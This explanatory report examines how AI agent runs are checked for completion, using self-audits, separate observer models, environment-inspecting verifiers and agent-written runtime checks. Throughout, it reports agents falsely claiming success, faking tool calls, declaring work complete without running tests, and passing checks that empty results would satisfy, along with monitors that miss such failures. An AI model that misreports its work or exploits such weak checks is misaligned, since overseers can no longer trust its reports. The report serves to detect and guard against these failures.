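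The robots' self-assessment was more reliable when a tool reported a specific failure. When the place tool reported that a spot was occupied, or the grab tool reported that the arm was already holding something, the models usually changed their plan without human help. They were much less reliable at judging the whole task, when no single tool result confirmed that the mug and the cube were in the right places. Adding a tool that reports the final state may therefore improve a self-audit more than a stricter prompt would.

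A model's ability to predict its own shortcuts can help even before the run starts. Engineers at Trail of Bits have Codex draft the goal, list the ways a future model might satisfy it without doing the intended work, and close those loopholes. They say the model is often the first to find a loophole. They also treat a report of "no bugs found" as an intermediate result and write into the goal that the agent should keep looking. That suits heavily audited code, where another bug is always plausible, but elsewhere the same instruction could make an agent reject a correct answer.

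The advantage of full context shrinks in long runs. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. In *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user complained on OpenAI's forum that after compaction Codex declared components complete although nobody had run the live acceptance test. The user also said that some tests labelled "live" used only simulated parts. One complaint doesn't show how common the problem is, but an agent that has lost the original test log can audit only a summary of it, and should run the test again.

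### Making the audit cite its evidence

A stricter self-audit requires the agent to cite a tool result for every claim. For the checkout service, it would have to point to the benchmark run that produced 118 ms and the test run that followed the last edit. For a file review, it would have to quote a line from each file. If it never opened one of the files, it would have no line to quote, so the omission would be visible.

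Code has to verify the citations, because an agent that invents a claim could invent its source too. Smyth and colleagues mention an extreme case from METR's investigation of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore keep its own log of each tool call and result, which the agent can't edit, and check citations against it.

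Trail of Bits built a tool of this kind after noticing that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it. The tool, aicov, records which lines Codex has read, so an audit can use that record instead of the agent's memory. The company doesn't report how much this reduced skipping. The overclaiming experiment doesn't show this either, since its agents had to describe their scope but not support the description with citations. However, those agents almost never reported defects they hadn't fully read, which suggests that such a record would expose many weak reviews.

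A reading record can't show that the agent understood what it read. Agents missed about a third of the planted defects even in runs where they opened every file. Coverage shouldn't simply become a second goal, either. When Trail of Bits used Codex to look for bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library, the agent kept returning to the same part of the code. The engineers added a coverage requirement to the prompt, but Codex then pursued coverage and got worse at finding bugs. They had more success when they asked Codex to identify the five most promising areas, gave each one to a separate session, and let a sixth session explore the rest.

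## Having a separate observer judge the run

Trail of Bits' reading record establishes which lines the agent has read without relying on the agent's own account. A harness can also have an observer, a separate model that did none of the work, judge the whole run. The observer starts with a fresh context, but it has only the information the harness gives it. Much of the evidence on observers concerns that limit.

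### How Claude Code's /goal works

Codex has the working model audit itself, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code has a separate model judge whether the goal has been met. The user types `/goal` and a condition of up to 4,000 characters, which also serves as the agent's first instruction. Each time the agent finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to the second model. By default, this is a small, fast model that Claude Code also uses for minor tasks such as naming sessions. The second model returns one of three verdicts and a short reason.

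| Verdict | What Claude Code does next |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | Starts another turn and gives the agent the reason as guidance |
| Met | Clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason |

Suppose the condition is that checkout latency is below 120 ms on the benchmark and the correctness tests pass. The agent rewrites a database query and ends its turn by saying that latency should now be under the target. The observer returns "not yet met", giving the lack of a benchmark result in the conversation as the reason, so the agent runs the benchmark in its next turn. It gets 118 ms, but a correctness test fails. The observer again returns "not yet met", this time citing the failed test. Once the agent has fixed the failure and rerun both the benchmark and the tests, the observer can return "met".

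The observer calls no tools, so it can infer that a benchmark result is out of date only by seeing that the agent edited the code after the benchmark ran. If the agent runs a script that prints "all tests passed" without testing anything, the output may look genuine to the observer.

Ordinary code handles some situations that the observer would handle badly. If the agent answers the observer for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user with the goal still set. If a subagent or background command is still running at the end of a turn, Claude Code postpones the evaluation until a turn ends with nothing running. After 30 minutes of waiting, it prompts the agent to check the running tasks and fix or stop any that are stuck.

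The command is a wrapper around a Stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs whenever the agent finishes a turn. Users can write a Stop hook that uses a script instead of a model as the observer. They can also choose a stronger observer model, but the same setting changes the model used for session titles and some other background tasks.

### Observers that watch for progress

KodeAgent, a software library for building agents, includes an observer with a narrower task. It reads the chat history at a set interval and looks for loops and stalled plans. Its response has four fields: whether the agent is making progress, whether it is in a loop, a reason of at most 15 to 20 words, and a correction message for the agent. None of these fields records whether the task is complete. The observer could catch an airline agent that looks up the same reservation eleven times, but it has no way to report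 that the agent's closing message describes a refund nobody issued.

Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, combined progress and completion in one check. Magentic-One is a team of agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code under the direction of a lead agent, the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator begins with a task ledger, which lists known facts, facts to look up, guesses and a plan. Before each step it fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

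- Is the request fully satisfied?
- Is the team looping or repeating itself?
- Is it making forward progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction should that agent receive?

Each time the Orchestrator detects a loop or a lack of progress, it adds one to a counter. The team continues while the counter is at two or below, which leaves room to recover from small errors. When the counter exceeds two, the Orchestrator leaves the loop, writes down what may have gone wrong and what it has learned, and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts and start on the new plan.

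Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that only chose the next agent, and performance on GAIA, a set of questions that require several tools, fell by 31%. The simpler version lacked planning and explicit instructions as well as progress checks, so the result doesn't isolate the value of checking progress. The experiment used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The Orchestrator is only partly a separate observer, since it judges progress on a plan it wrote.

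A robot can fail for physical reasons even after doing everything sensible, so its observer needs to distinguish that kind of failure from unfinished work. *Goal completion critic*, a prompt from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), has a separate model choose between "achieved", "not achieved despite best effort, stop" and "not yet achieved, continue". Repeated failed grasps can justify stopping. The critic should choose "continue" if the robot has only talked about what it would do, or claims success without any action or snapshot of the room to support it. The critic has no tools, but its log includes snapshots of the environment, so it doesn't have to rely only on the robot's account.

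### The builder's choices

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a more ambitious observer, part of a system for building whole applications. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator opens the application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. The evaluator also tests the database and the interfaces between components. Before each stage of work, the generator and the evaluator agree on the criteria for calling it done. One stage, which covered a game's level editor, had 27 criteria.

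| Observer | Model | Evidence | Power over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's /goal | A small, fast model by default | The conversation | Continues or ends it |
| KodeAgent | Set by the developer | The chat history | Gives advice |
| Magentic-One | The lead agent's own model | The ledgers and the conversation | Revises the plan or ends the run |
| DFKI's critic | o4-mini, a small OpenAI model | A log with snapshots of the environment | Continues or ends it |
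| Anthropic's application evaluator | Claude, as a separate agent | The running application | Fails a stage and returns it for more work |

Using a different model may help when the worker has misread the task, because a second copy of the same model could misread it in the same way. But a separate prompt and context can help even with the same model. The Anthropic engineer found it much easier to make a standalone evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. Separation alone didn't remove the leniency, though. In early runs the evaluator found real faults, then concluded they were minor and approved the work. The engineer searched its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and revised its prompt over several rounds before the grading seemed reasonable.

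An observer with authority over whether the run continues can do more good than one that only advises, but its errors also do more harm. A wrong "met" ends the run with a false success. A wrong "not yet met" adds another turn and may lead the agent to alter work that was already right. A wrong "impossible" makes the agent abandon a task it could have finished. When the observer only advises, like KodeAgent's, the agent can ignore its advice, whether good or bad.

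The choice of evidence has received the most testing, beginning with observers that see only the record of the run.

### Advani's test of transcript judges

Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public τ²-Bench leaderboard. Of these, 1,730 had failed, according to the final database state. Advani labeled each failed run by searching the agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" and "your refund has been processed" marked a false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" and "transferring you to a human" marked an honest failure. Messages with phrases from both sets or neither were labeled ambiguous.

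| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 21% |

The last three columns are shares of the failed runs. The false-success share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

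Human labels on 200 of the failed runs matched the phrase rule 91.5% of the time. The rule is still cruder than the name "false success" suggests, because it doesn't compare the agent's message with its tool calls. An agent that cancelled the wrong flight and truthfully reported the cancellation would count as a false success.

Advani then asked five models to judge whether the agent had completed the task and to state their confidence. The central test used about 95 false successes and 105 true successes. The judges saw the full record, the record without its closing message, or the record with all the agent's prose removed. Advani also tried two other prompts, one with a checklist and one with instructions to go through the run turn by turn. Three of the judges also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions. The table gives the AUROC for telling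 false successes from true ones.

| Judge | Full record | No closing message | Checklist | No agent prose | Turn by turn | With specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | not tested |
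| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | not tested |

With about 200 runs, each figure is uncertain by roughly ±0.08, so small differences between prompts mean little. But no judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, and several did no better than guessing. The last column is the most surprising, because those judges had the list of expected actions, and comparing it with the actual calls should have exposed many of the failures.

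Simple text classifiers did much better. Advani trained standard statistical models to separate false successes from true ones, using the single words and adjacent word pairs in each run and giving more weight to rarer ones. On tasks absent from the training data, one classifier reached an AUROC of 0.83. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The classifier depends on the vocabulary of the domain it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest version's AUROC to 0.79–0.83.

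The classifier may also have learned the labelling rule, since every false success had to contain one of the listed phrases and the true successes did not. Advani retrained it without the closing messages and still got 0.92, so it probably wasn't simply copying the rule. However, 0.92 is close to the result when runs of the same task appear in both training and test data, where a classifier can also improve its score by learning which tasks usually go wrong.

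### What the review figures imply

Advani also estimates how many false successes each method would catch if people had time to review one run in ten. The classifier would catch 72% and the best judge 13%. However, the published precision shows that the two methods were tested on data with different shares of false successes. Half of the runs that the classifier flagged were false successes, so flagging 10% of all runs found false successes equal to 5% of all runs. If those were 72% of the total, false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test data. The same calculation gives about 45% for the judge's test data. With that many false successes, even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging one run in ten.

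The judge still performs poorly after correcting for this. It flagged 13% of the false successes and about 8% of the sound runs. If 7% of runs were false successes, the same threshold would flag about 8% of all runs, and roughly nine in ten of the flagged runs would be sound.

The classifier's 72% is also probably too high for an operator whose customers bring new kinds of request. Its recall and precision at the three flag rates Advani reports imply an AUROC of about 0.91, well above the 0.83 it reached on new tasks.

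### The AppWorld result

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, a simulated collection of personal apps for email, payments, shopping and music. Some AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the label doesn't depend on how they phrase a message. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". This figure covers only two agent designs, both of which sometimes recorded "fail". Advani excluded two other designs that always recorded "success" when they finished.

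In the AppWorld test, three judges read the sequence of calls. The best had an AUROC of 0.54, compared with 0.95 for a classifier. These scores are weak evidence of whether judges can detect failure, because the test contained no successful runs. It measured whether a judge found false successes more suspicious than admitted failures. A perfect judge would mark both as failures with full confidence and score 0.5. An operator doesn't need a classifier to tell the two apart either, since the agent's own status entry already records whether it claimed success or admitted failure.

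Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.27 to 0.37, which means it usually rated the false successes as more complete than the admitted failures. Advani suggests that the model took long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of success, even when the agent had read data but changed nothing.

### Do judges believe confident language?

Advani argues that judges on τ²-Bench give runs credit for confident closing language. Three of the judges gave failed runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 higher when the closing message was honest than when it was confident. For more direct evidence, Advani ran a small experiment in which GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of honestly reported failures to claim success, while the tool calls stayed the same. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

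But the wording can't be the whole cause. When Advani removed the closing message, the best AUROC rose only to 0.64, and with all the agent's prose removed, no judge scored above 0.61. The judges still couldn't tell from the tool calls whether the agent had done the task.

The study is also a workshop paper by a single author, with GPT-5 as the second annotator in the label check. None of the five judges is among today's best models, and the AppWorld runs come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The study is good evidence that asking a model "did the agent succeed?" can produce a nearly useless check, but it doesn't show how a current model would do with a better procedure.

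Letting the customer check the result might reduce false successes. In the airline and retail domains only the agent can change the database, but in telecom the simulated customer can also act on and inspect the state. Only 15 of the 442 telecom failures were false successes, perhaps because it is harder for an agent to falsely claim success when the customer can see whether the problem is fixed. But telecom also has different tasks, largely device troubleshooting, and Advani had only one domain of this kind, so the cause could be something else.

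### What changes when the observer sees more

*trajectory-judge* tests how much a fuller record helps. It uses 100 correct runs of the simulated refund desk and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply was identical to the one in the correct version. For instance, the agent might issue the right refund without first checking that the customer was eligible.

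An observer that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because their requests and replies were identical, so these rates don't show even partial detection. When the same small open model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

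The instruction to check each step accounted for part of the improvement. When the observer could see every step but had to judge only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than matching correct runs. When it checked each step, the difference was 100 points. A smaller model given the step-by-step prompt flagged every correct run, so it would be useless as a monitor. Claude Code uses a small model by default, so it makes sense to test that model on some known failures and successes before relying on it.

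Even the successful observer rarely checked what the agent promised. In 50 runs, the inserted fault was one of four sentences that made an invented promise to the customer. The observer always caught one of these sentences, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

This result is much better than Advani's, but the tasks are much easier. Each correct run follows a fixed six-step script, and the observer can compare it with the written procedure. 100 correct runs are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 3.6%. If faults occurred in 5% of runs, nearly half of the alarms would be false at that rate.

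Judges also do better when the question concerns a specific act. In *ScopeBench* (2026), a model judged whether agents had gone outside their permitted scope, and five people labelled the same 100 runs. All five people agreed on 68 runs, and the judge matched them on 67 of those, including all 57 violations. The majority considered 26 of the 100 runs to be within scope. The judge flagged nine of these as violations, but at least one person had also flagged eight of the nine.

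A record that starts out complete may lose detail if compaction shortens it or a subagent returns only its result. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured the effect by showing seven models the same runs in different forms. They counted only cases that a judge had got right from the original record. The judges lost about 31% of these correct verdicts when the researchers bundled several operations into one or hid the steps of a delegated task, and 20% when they replaced earlier history with a marker.

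Some of the lost verdicts became wrong, and for others the judge gave no usable answer. Judges that answered directly were more likely to be wrong, while judges that had to list their evidence first were more likely to abstain. For a runtime check, abstaining is usually safer, provided the harness doesn't treat a missing verdict as a pass. Restoring the missing steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts, so an observer should receive any subagents' records as well as their summaries.

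### A stronger observer for computer use

Agents that operate a computer through its screen produce a record of actions and screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an observer for such runs, built on GPT-5.2. The observer first writes a list of criteria from the task alone. Earlier versions wrote and scored the criteria in one step, and the model tended to invent criteria that suited whatever the agent had done.

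Next, the observer scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones, so that it doesn't overlook a crucial image in the middle of a long run. It scores each criterion with and without the screenshots, and a difference between the two scores can reveal a claim that the images don't support. If the screenshots contradict what the agent said, the observer relies on the screenshots. In a separate pass, it checks for side effects, such as an unrequested warranty in a shopping basket.

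Rosset and colleagues report that the new observer judged 1% to 8% of failed runs to be successes, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager and at least 22% for WebJudge, two earlier observers. It agreed with human labels about as often as people agreed with each other. Its newer model may explain some of the difference, since WebVoyager and WebJudge normally run on the older GPT-4o and o4-mini. But in the team's development log, better criteria alone accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with human labels.

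Advani's finding therefore doesn't apply to every observer that works from a record. This observer used a newer model, a more careful procedure, and screenshots, which the agent did not write. It also judged finished runs, and repeating its many model calls after every turn would be expensive.

Screenshots can also leave out evidence needed to judge a run. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a model that judged from screenshots and the action record with code that read the application's exact state. It reports that the code matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while the model matched them on 95. Two documents can look the same on screen when only one is right, and a terminal window shows only the last part of a long log.

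### Observers that inspect the environment

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the general argument for letting observers gather evidence. A judge may lack facts that the record of the run leaves out, or outside facts such as the current recommended dose of a drug, and it can't get either kind by reasoning more.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds an observer on this principle. One model turns the task into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't narrow the goal to "the provided tests pass". Another breaks the agent's account into separate claims. Further models propose a way to check each requirement, run the check on the files the agent produced, and review the result. Ordinary code combines the results into a verdict. It doesn't give a pass if all the evidence comes from the record of the run, and it doesn't count a crashed check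 as a success.

The first test used 36 command-line tasks, each with five finished runs, some passing and some failing. The observer had to pick a passing run, and did so on 30 tasks, compared with 24 for an observer that used the same model but only read the record, and about 28 for the record-reading method's best published setup. The scoring somewhat favours the new observer, because it sorts runs into a few broad grades and Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a passing run was among those tied for first place.

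Sun and colleagues also used the observer during runs. The agent submitted claims as it worked, and the observer returned any it could refute along with a counterexample. In two of the three benchmarks, an agent that tried to stop without a passing verdict had to continue, up to three times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
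| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one mathematics problem, the agent's first answer was wrong by about e^−34.6, or one part in a thousand trillion, which was too small an error for its numerical checks to detect. The observer used algebra to show that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so chance could explain part of the gain. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the observer and 6 only without it. If the observer made no difference, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about one time in twenty. Runs with the observer also took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues didn't give the agent working alone the same extra computation, so some of the benefit may have come from that computation.

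Access to the environment didn't prevent the observer from making six errors in the first test. In two, it passed a failed run after checking it against files that the agent had left behind. In two more, it read a clause of the task too literally and rejected the only correct run. In the last two, it couldn't perform the decisive check, which in one case needed an image-recognition model that its sandbox couldn't run.

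The observer also found a fault in a matrix calculation program that had passed the benchmark's official tests. It tried 4,083 inputs and found one, with very large numbers, for which the program failed to meet the condition stated in the task. The agent's own stress test had turned up a similar failure, but the agent delivered the code anyway.

The evaluator that clicked through applications brought similar benefits at a similar kind of cost. When a single agent built a video-game maker, its editors looked fine, but the characters in the game did not respond to the controls. The full system produced a working game but cost more than twenty times as much. That figure includes the planner and a much larger specification, and the comparison rests on one engineer's impressions of a few projects. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer had the evaluator check the work only once, at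 the end. The evaluator had become an unnecessary expense for tasks the model could already do reliably by itself.

It is cheaper to have code collect the evidence and a model interpret it. *Agent World Model* (2026) uses code to compare database snapshots from before and after the run, then gives a judge the differences along with the record of the run. In one case, an agent misled by a tool-calling error created a duplicate of an event and added a session to the duplicate. Those calls succeeded, so a judge reading only the record might have passed the run, but the snapshots showed that the original event hadn't changed. In another case, the snapshots were identical, so code that expected a change would have reported a failure. The judge could see from the record that the request had succeeded without needing to change the database.

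## Having the agent write its checks as code

A check written as code takes almost no compute to run, so it can test every step of a task, which would take too many resources for most observers. Someone has to write the check first, and an agent that has just worked out how to do the task is an obvious choice.

Writing checks as code suits recurring work. An agent can write a program to do a daily job instead of doing the job itself each time. The program runs without calling a model, so it is fast, and people can read its rules. But the environment may change while nobody is watching, so the agent also writes runtime checks into the program. When a check fails, an alarm calls the agent back to investigate and revise the code.

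*Wactorz* (2026), a system that runs code written by a language model, has a simple version of this. If the code keeps producing errors, the system sends it back to the model with the error report, and the model repairs it. But a program can do the wrong thing without producing an error. Cao and colleagues tested whether agents write checks that catch these silent failures.

### How the experiment worked

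Agents wrote programs for five tasks. Two were the arcade games Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, and Kangaroo, in which a kangaroo climbs through levels. The third was Craftax, an open-ended survival game. In the fourth, autoscaling, the program added and removed servers to keep a simulated online service within its targets. In the fifth, AppWorld, it compiled a daily report from simulated apps. Codex, running OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, wrote the programs for the main results, and parts of the study were repeated with Claude Code and five open-weight models.

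Each agent ran its program, studied the failures, revised the code and tested it again. Only the task score decided which version was kept, so nothing rewarded an agent for writing good checks.

Some of the programs used a format that required each rule to list the assumptions it relied on, and each assumption to have a check that ran at every step. A check could return "confirmed", "contradicted" or no verdict, much like the three verdicts that Leucker and Schallhart recommend. If a check returned "contradicted" at least three times in an episode, and more often than "confirmed", it counted as broken and raised an alarm for that episode.

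Cao and colleagues then froze the programs and changed the environment. Separate agent sessions, which had seen neither the programs nor their checks, wrote all but nine of the changes. One change made new servers take fifteen minutes to start instead of three. Another swapped the sender and the receiver in a payment app's lists. Each program ran for ten episodes under each change and counted as failed if it kept less than half of its original score. A check counted as missing the failure if it raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes.

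### How many failures the checks missed

The table compares Codex's checks with two detectors outside the program. The outcome rule is the one-line rule described earlier, which raises an alarm when the count of successes falls below half its usual level. The general monitor learns the usual ranges of many statistics, such as how often each kind of object moves or disappears, from 20 normal episodes. It raises an alarm when a new episode falls outside those ranges. The last three columns cover cases in which the environment changed but the program still worked.

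| Task | Failures | Missed by own checks | Missed by outcome rule | Missed by general monitor | Needless alarms, own checks | Needless alarms, outcome rule | Needless alarms, general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% | 23% | 11% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 58% |
| Autoscaling | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | not available | 61% | 0% | not available | 40% |
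| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 32% | 7% | 100% |

Codex's checks missed more than half of the failures in four of the five tasks. A one-line rule that checks the program's outcome did far better wherever the program could read that outcome, except in Craftax. The rule isn't available in AppWorld because the program has no way to check whether its report is correct.

The general monitor had advantages that the agents' checks lacked. It started from 20 normal episodes, and Cao and colleagues had revised it over three earlier rounds of Seaquest changes. It is also much better at detecting change than failure. Across all 40 Seaquest programs, including those without checks, about 30% of the combinations of program and change ended in failure. The failure rate was 36% among combinations that set off the general monitor, so its alarms were weak evidence that a program needed repair. The rate was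 82% among combinations that set off the outcome rule. In Craftax, the general monitor was useless because it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed.

The miss rates for the agents' own checks are imprecise, because few programs had checks and a handful of changes caused most of the failures. The 95% interval for Kangaroo is 13% to 91%. The evidence is strongest in AppWorld, where the checks in 55 programs by four models missed 84% of 415 failures (interval 73% to 93%). Cao and colleagues chose the AppWorld failure criterion after two earlier criteria had produced too few failures, but they fixed it in advance for a replication with 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95% of failures. Switching models didn't help much either. The checks in programs by the six other models missed 65% of those programs' autoscaling failures.

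A more sensitive alarm threshold didn't solve the problem either. In Seaquest, an alarm at the first contradiction would have cut the misses to 11%, but it would also have gone off in 79% of unchanged episodes. Normal play contradicts the checks too, so the number of contradictions doesn't separate good episodes from bad ones.

### Checks that never apply

One Codex program for Seaquest had a rule for pursuing a visible diver. Its pickup check tested whether the number of divers aboard rose when the submarine touched a diver. Then a change made nearby divers swim away. The submarine kept chasing them but never touched one, so the check neither passed nor failed in any of the ten episodes. The other checks passed because steering, firing and oxygen worked as before. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, and none of the checks detected the drop.

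The pickup check was correct. But the rule also relied on the assumption that chasing a diver leads to reaching it, which the agent had neither stated nor checked.

Conventional software has the same problem. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn existing tests into runtime checkers for server software. In a load test with network faults, only 44% of the checkers for one system and 37% of those for another ever ran. The checkers produced hardly any false alarms, but a checker that never runs can't produce any. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) found that 12 of 113 written rule clauses applied to no request. One restricted registered private receivers, but all 16 private receivers in that system were unregistered.

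It is worse when the harness treats missing material as a pass. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a bookkeeping task in which an agent had to repair transactions that didn't balance. The completion check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The prompt forbade deletion, but no code enforced this.

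Another of their checks was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for citations to law reports on a list of known ones, so it passed a document that cited an invented case in a report missing from the list. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of defect in their own catalogue of agent workflows, all of which had passed review. That count doesn't show how common the defect is elsewhere, but it suggests that reading such checks line by line isn't enough, since every line in the ledger check is a correct requirement.

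The remedy is to test first that the material exists, and to set a minimum amount where the author knows how much there should be. The ledger check now requires every original transaction to be present, which also catches partial deletion. A minimum set too high would reject legitimate work.

Scanning the code can find some empty checks before deployment. *ProgramBench* (2026) flags tests that make an assertion inside an "if" branch with no "else", because the assertion doesn't run when the condition is false. But a scan wouldn't have found the diver problem, because that check applied regularly until the environment changed.

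In the diver example, a record of how often each check applies would have revealed the problem, because the pickup check's confirmations would have dropped to zero. Cao and colleagues used 20 reference episodes to learn the normal range of contradictions for each Seaquest check, and raised an alarm when a count fell outside its range. This still missed 61% of failures. When they also tracked the range of confirmations, the misses fell to 15%, with false alarms on about 4% of unchanged episodes.

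They had picked those settings on the same data, so they then applied them unchanged to other programs. The miss rate was 11% to 20% for Codex's programs in three tasks and 48% for the autoscaling programs of the six other models. The method needs only counts from normal running, not new checks. Like the general monitor, it also reacts to some harmless changes, raising alarms in 10% to 33% of the cases in which those programs still worked.

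### What the checks cover

However clever its alarm rule, a monitor can use only the information it receives. Cao and colleagues write a monitor as M(h) = g(φ(h)), where h is the history of the episode, φ selects some of the recorded information, and g decides whether to raise an alarm. Let P₀ be the distribution of the selected information when the program works and P₁ its distribution when the program fails. Then

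1 − miss rate ≤ false-alarm rate + TV(P₁, P₀),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the distance is 0.3 and an operator accepts false alarms on 5% of sound episodes, the monitor must miss at least 65% of failures. If the selected information looks the same in both cases, the distance is zero, and the monitor can catch failures no more often than it raises false alarms. The only way to lower the limit on misses without accepting more false alarms is to select different information.

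Cao and colleagues tested whether coverage explained the misses by adding "relations" to each program's checks while keeping the program fixed. A relation is one statistic of one recorded variable, such as how often the number of divers aboard changes. A relation counted as informative if it had reacted to the same change in other programs, and as unrelated if it had hardly reacted. The table gives the share of failures missed, with the autoscaling figures pooled across all seven author models.

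| Checks | Seaquest | Autoscaling | Kangaroo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own checks alone | 52% | 65% | 48% |
| With unrelated relations | 50% | 63% | 48% |
| With the same number of informative relations | 4% | 4% | 20% |
| With 32 random relations | 4% | 4% | 15% |

The informative relations show that the records contained signs of most failures, but choosing those relations, unlike choosing random ones, required knowing what had changed. In Seaquest, one random relation barely helped, eight halved the misses to 25%, and 32 reduced them to 4%. A change that ruins a program apparently disturbs so many statistics that a large enough random selection will include some of them.

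False alarms on unchanged episodes hardly rose. However, the relations came from the general monitor's statistics, which in Seaquest raised alarms in 71% of cases where a program still worked after a change. A check with many random relations would probably have the same weakness.

### Telling the agent what the checks are for

The original instructions for Seaquest presented the checks as part of playing the game, without mentioning that the program would later run alone or that an alarm would call back the agent that wrote it. Cao and colleagues had 16 new Codex sessions write programs under these instructions and another 16 under the same instructions plus one paragraph. The added paragraph explained that the game might change without notice, that the agent would be called back for repairs only if a check failed, and that an alarm in an unchanged game would waste a call.

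The extra paragraph reduced misses from 69% to 6% (95% interval 0% to 21%). False alarms on unchanged episodes rose from 6% to 10%. Cao and colleagues had predicted in writing that these checks would still miss at least 30%.

All 16 of the informed programs included a progress check, which none of the others had. One required the submarine to deliver six divers within a set time of its last full delivery, measured in multiples of the time an oxygen refill took. An agent can write a check like this without anticipating what might go wrong, because if divers flee, the controls reverse or torpedoes start killing the divers, the deliveries stop and the deadline passes. Without their progress checks, the informed programs would have missed 70% of failures, about as many as the programs written under the original instructions.

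Builders should check that successes keep happening, as well as that each action has its expected effect. An automated refund desk, for instance, could raise an alarm when no refund has gone through for much longer than usual. Builders need to set the deadline carefully, because progress checks caused most of the false alarms in Seaquest.

AppWorld has no such count of successes. Its original instructions already stated that the program would run alone and that a failed check would raise an alarm, yet new Codex programs missed 95% of failures. With a paragraph like the one for Seaquest added to the instructions, they missed none of 122 failures. Those failures came from only eight damaging changes, so the 95% interval for the miss rate still extends to 37%.

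These programs cross-checked their sources by testing whether the pages of a list were complete and didn't overlap, whether a filtered search returned the same items as filtering the full list, and whether entries in a list matched the detailed records. If an app starts to list only the first track of each playlist, the program can still compare the list with the playlist's own record. Code can likewise recompute an agent's reported total from its tool results. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses deterministic checks to decide which runs to roll back and repair.

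Cross-checking made the programs nearly three times as long, and their reports were correct on 96% of ordinary days instead of 100%. Cross-checking also can't detect an error that affects both sources in the same way.

The extra paragraph did little to help weaker models. In AppWorld, checks written by three open-weight models still missed 84%, 87% and 100% of failures. Without the paragraph, Mistral-Medium-3.5's checks missed only 51%, but half of its programs contained a check that raised an alarm every day. Cao and colleagues tested the paragraph only in Seaquest and AppWorld, so it may work less well elsewhere, even for Codex.

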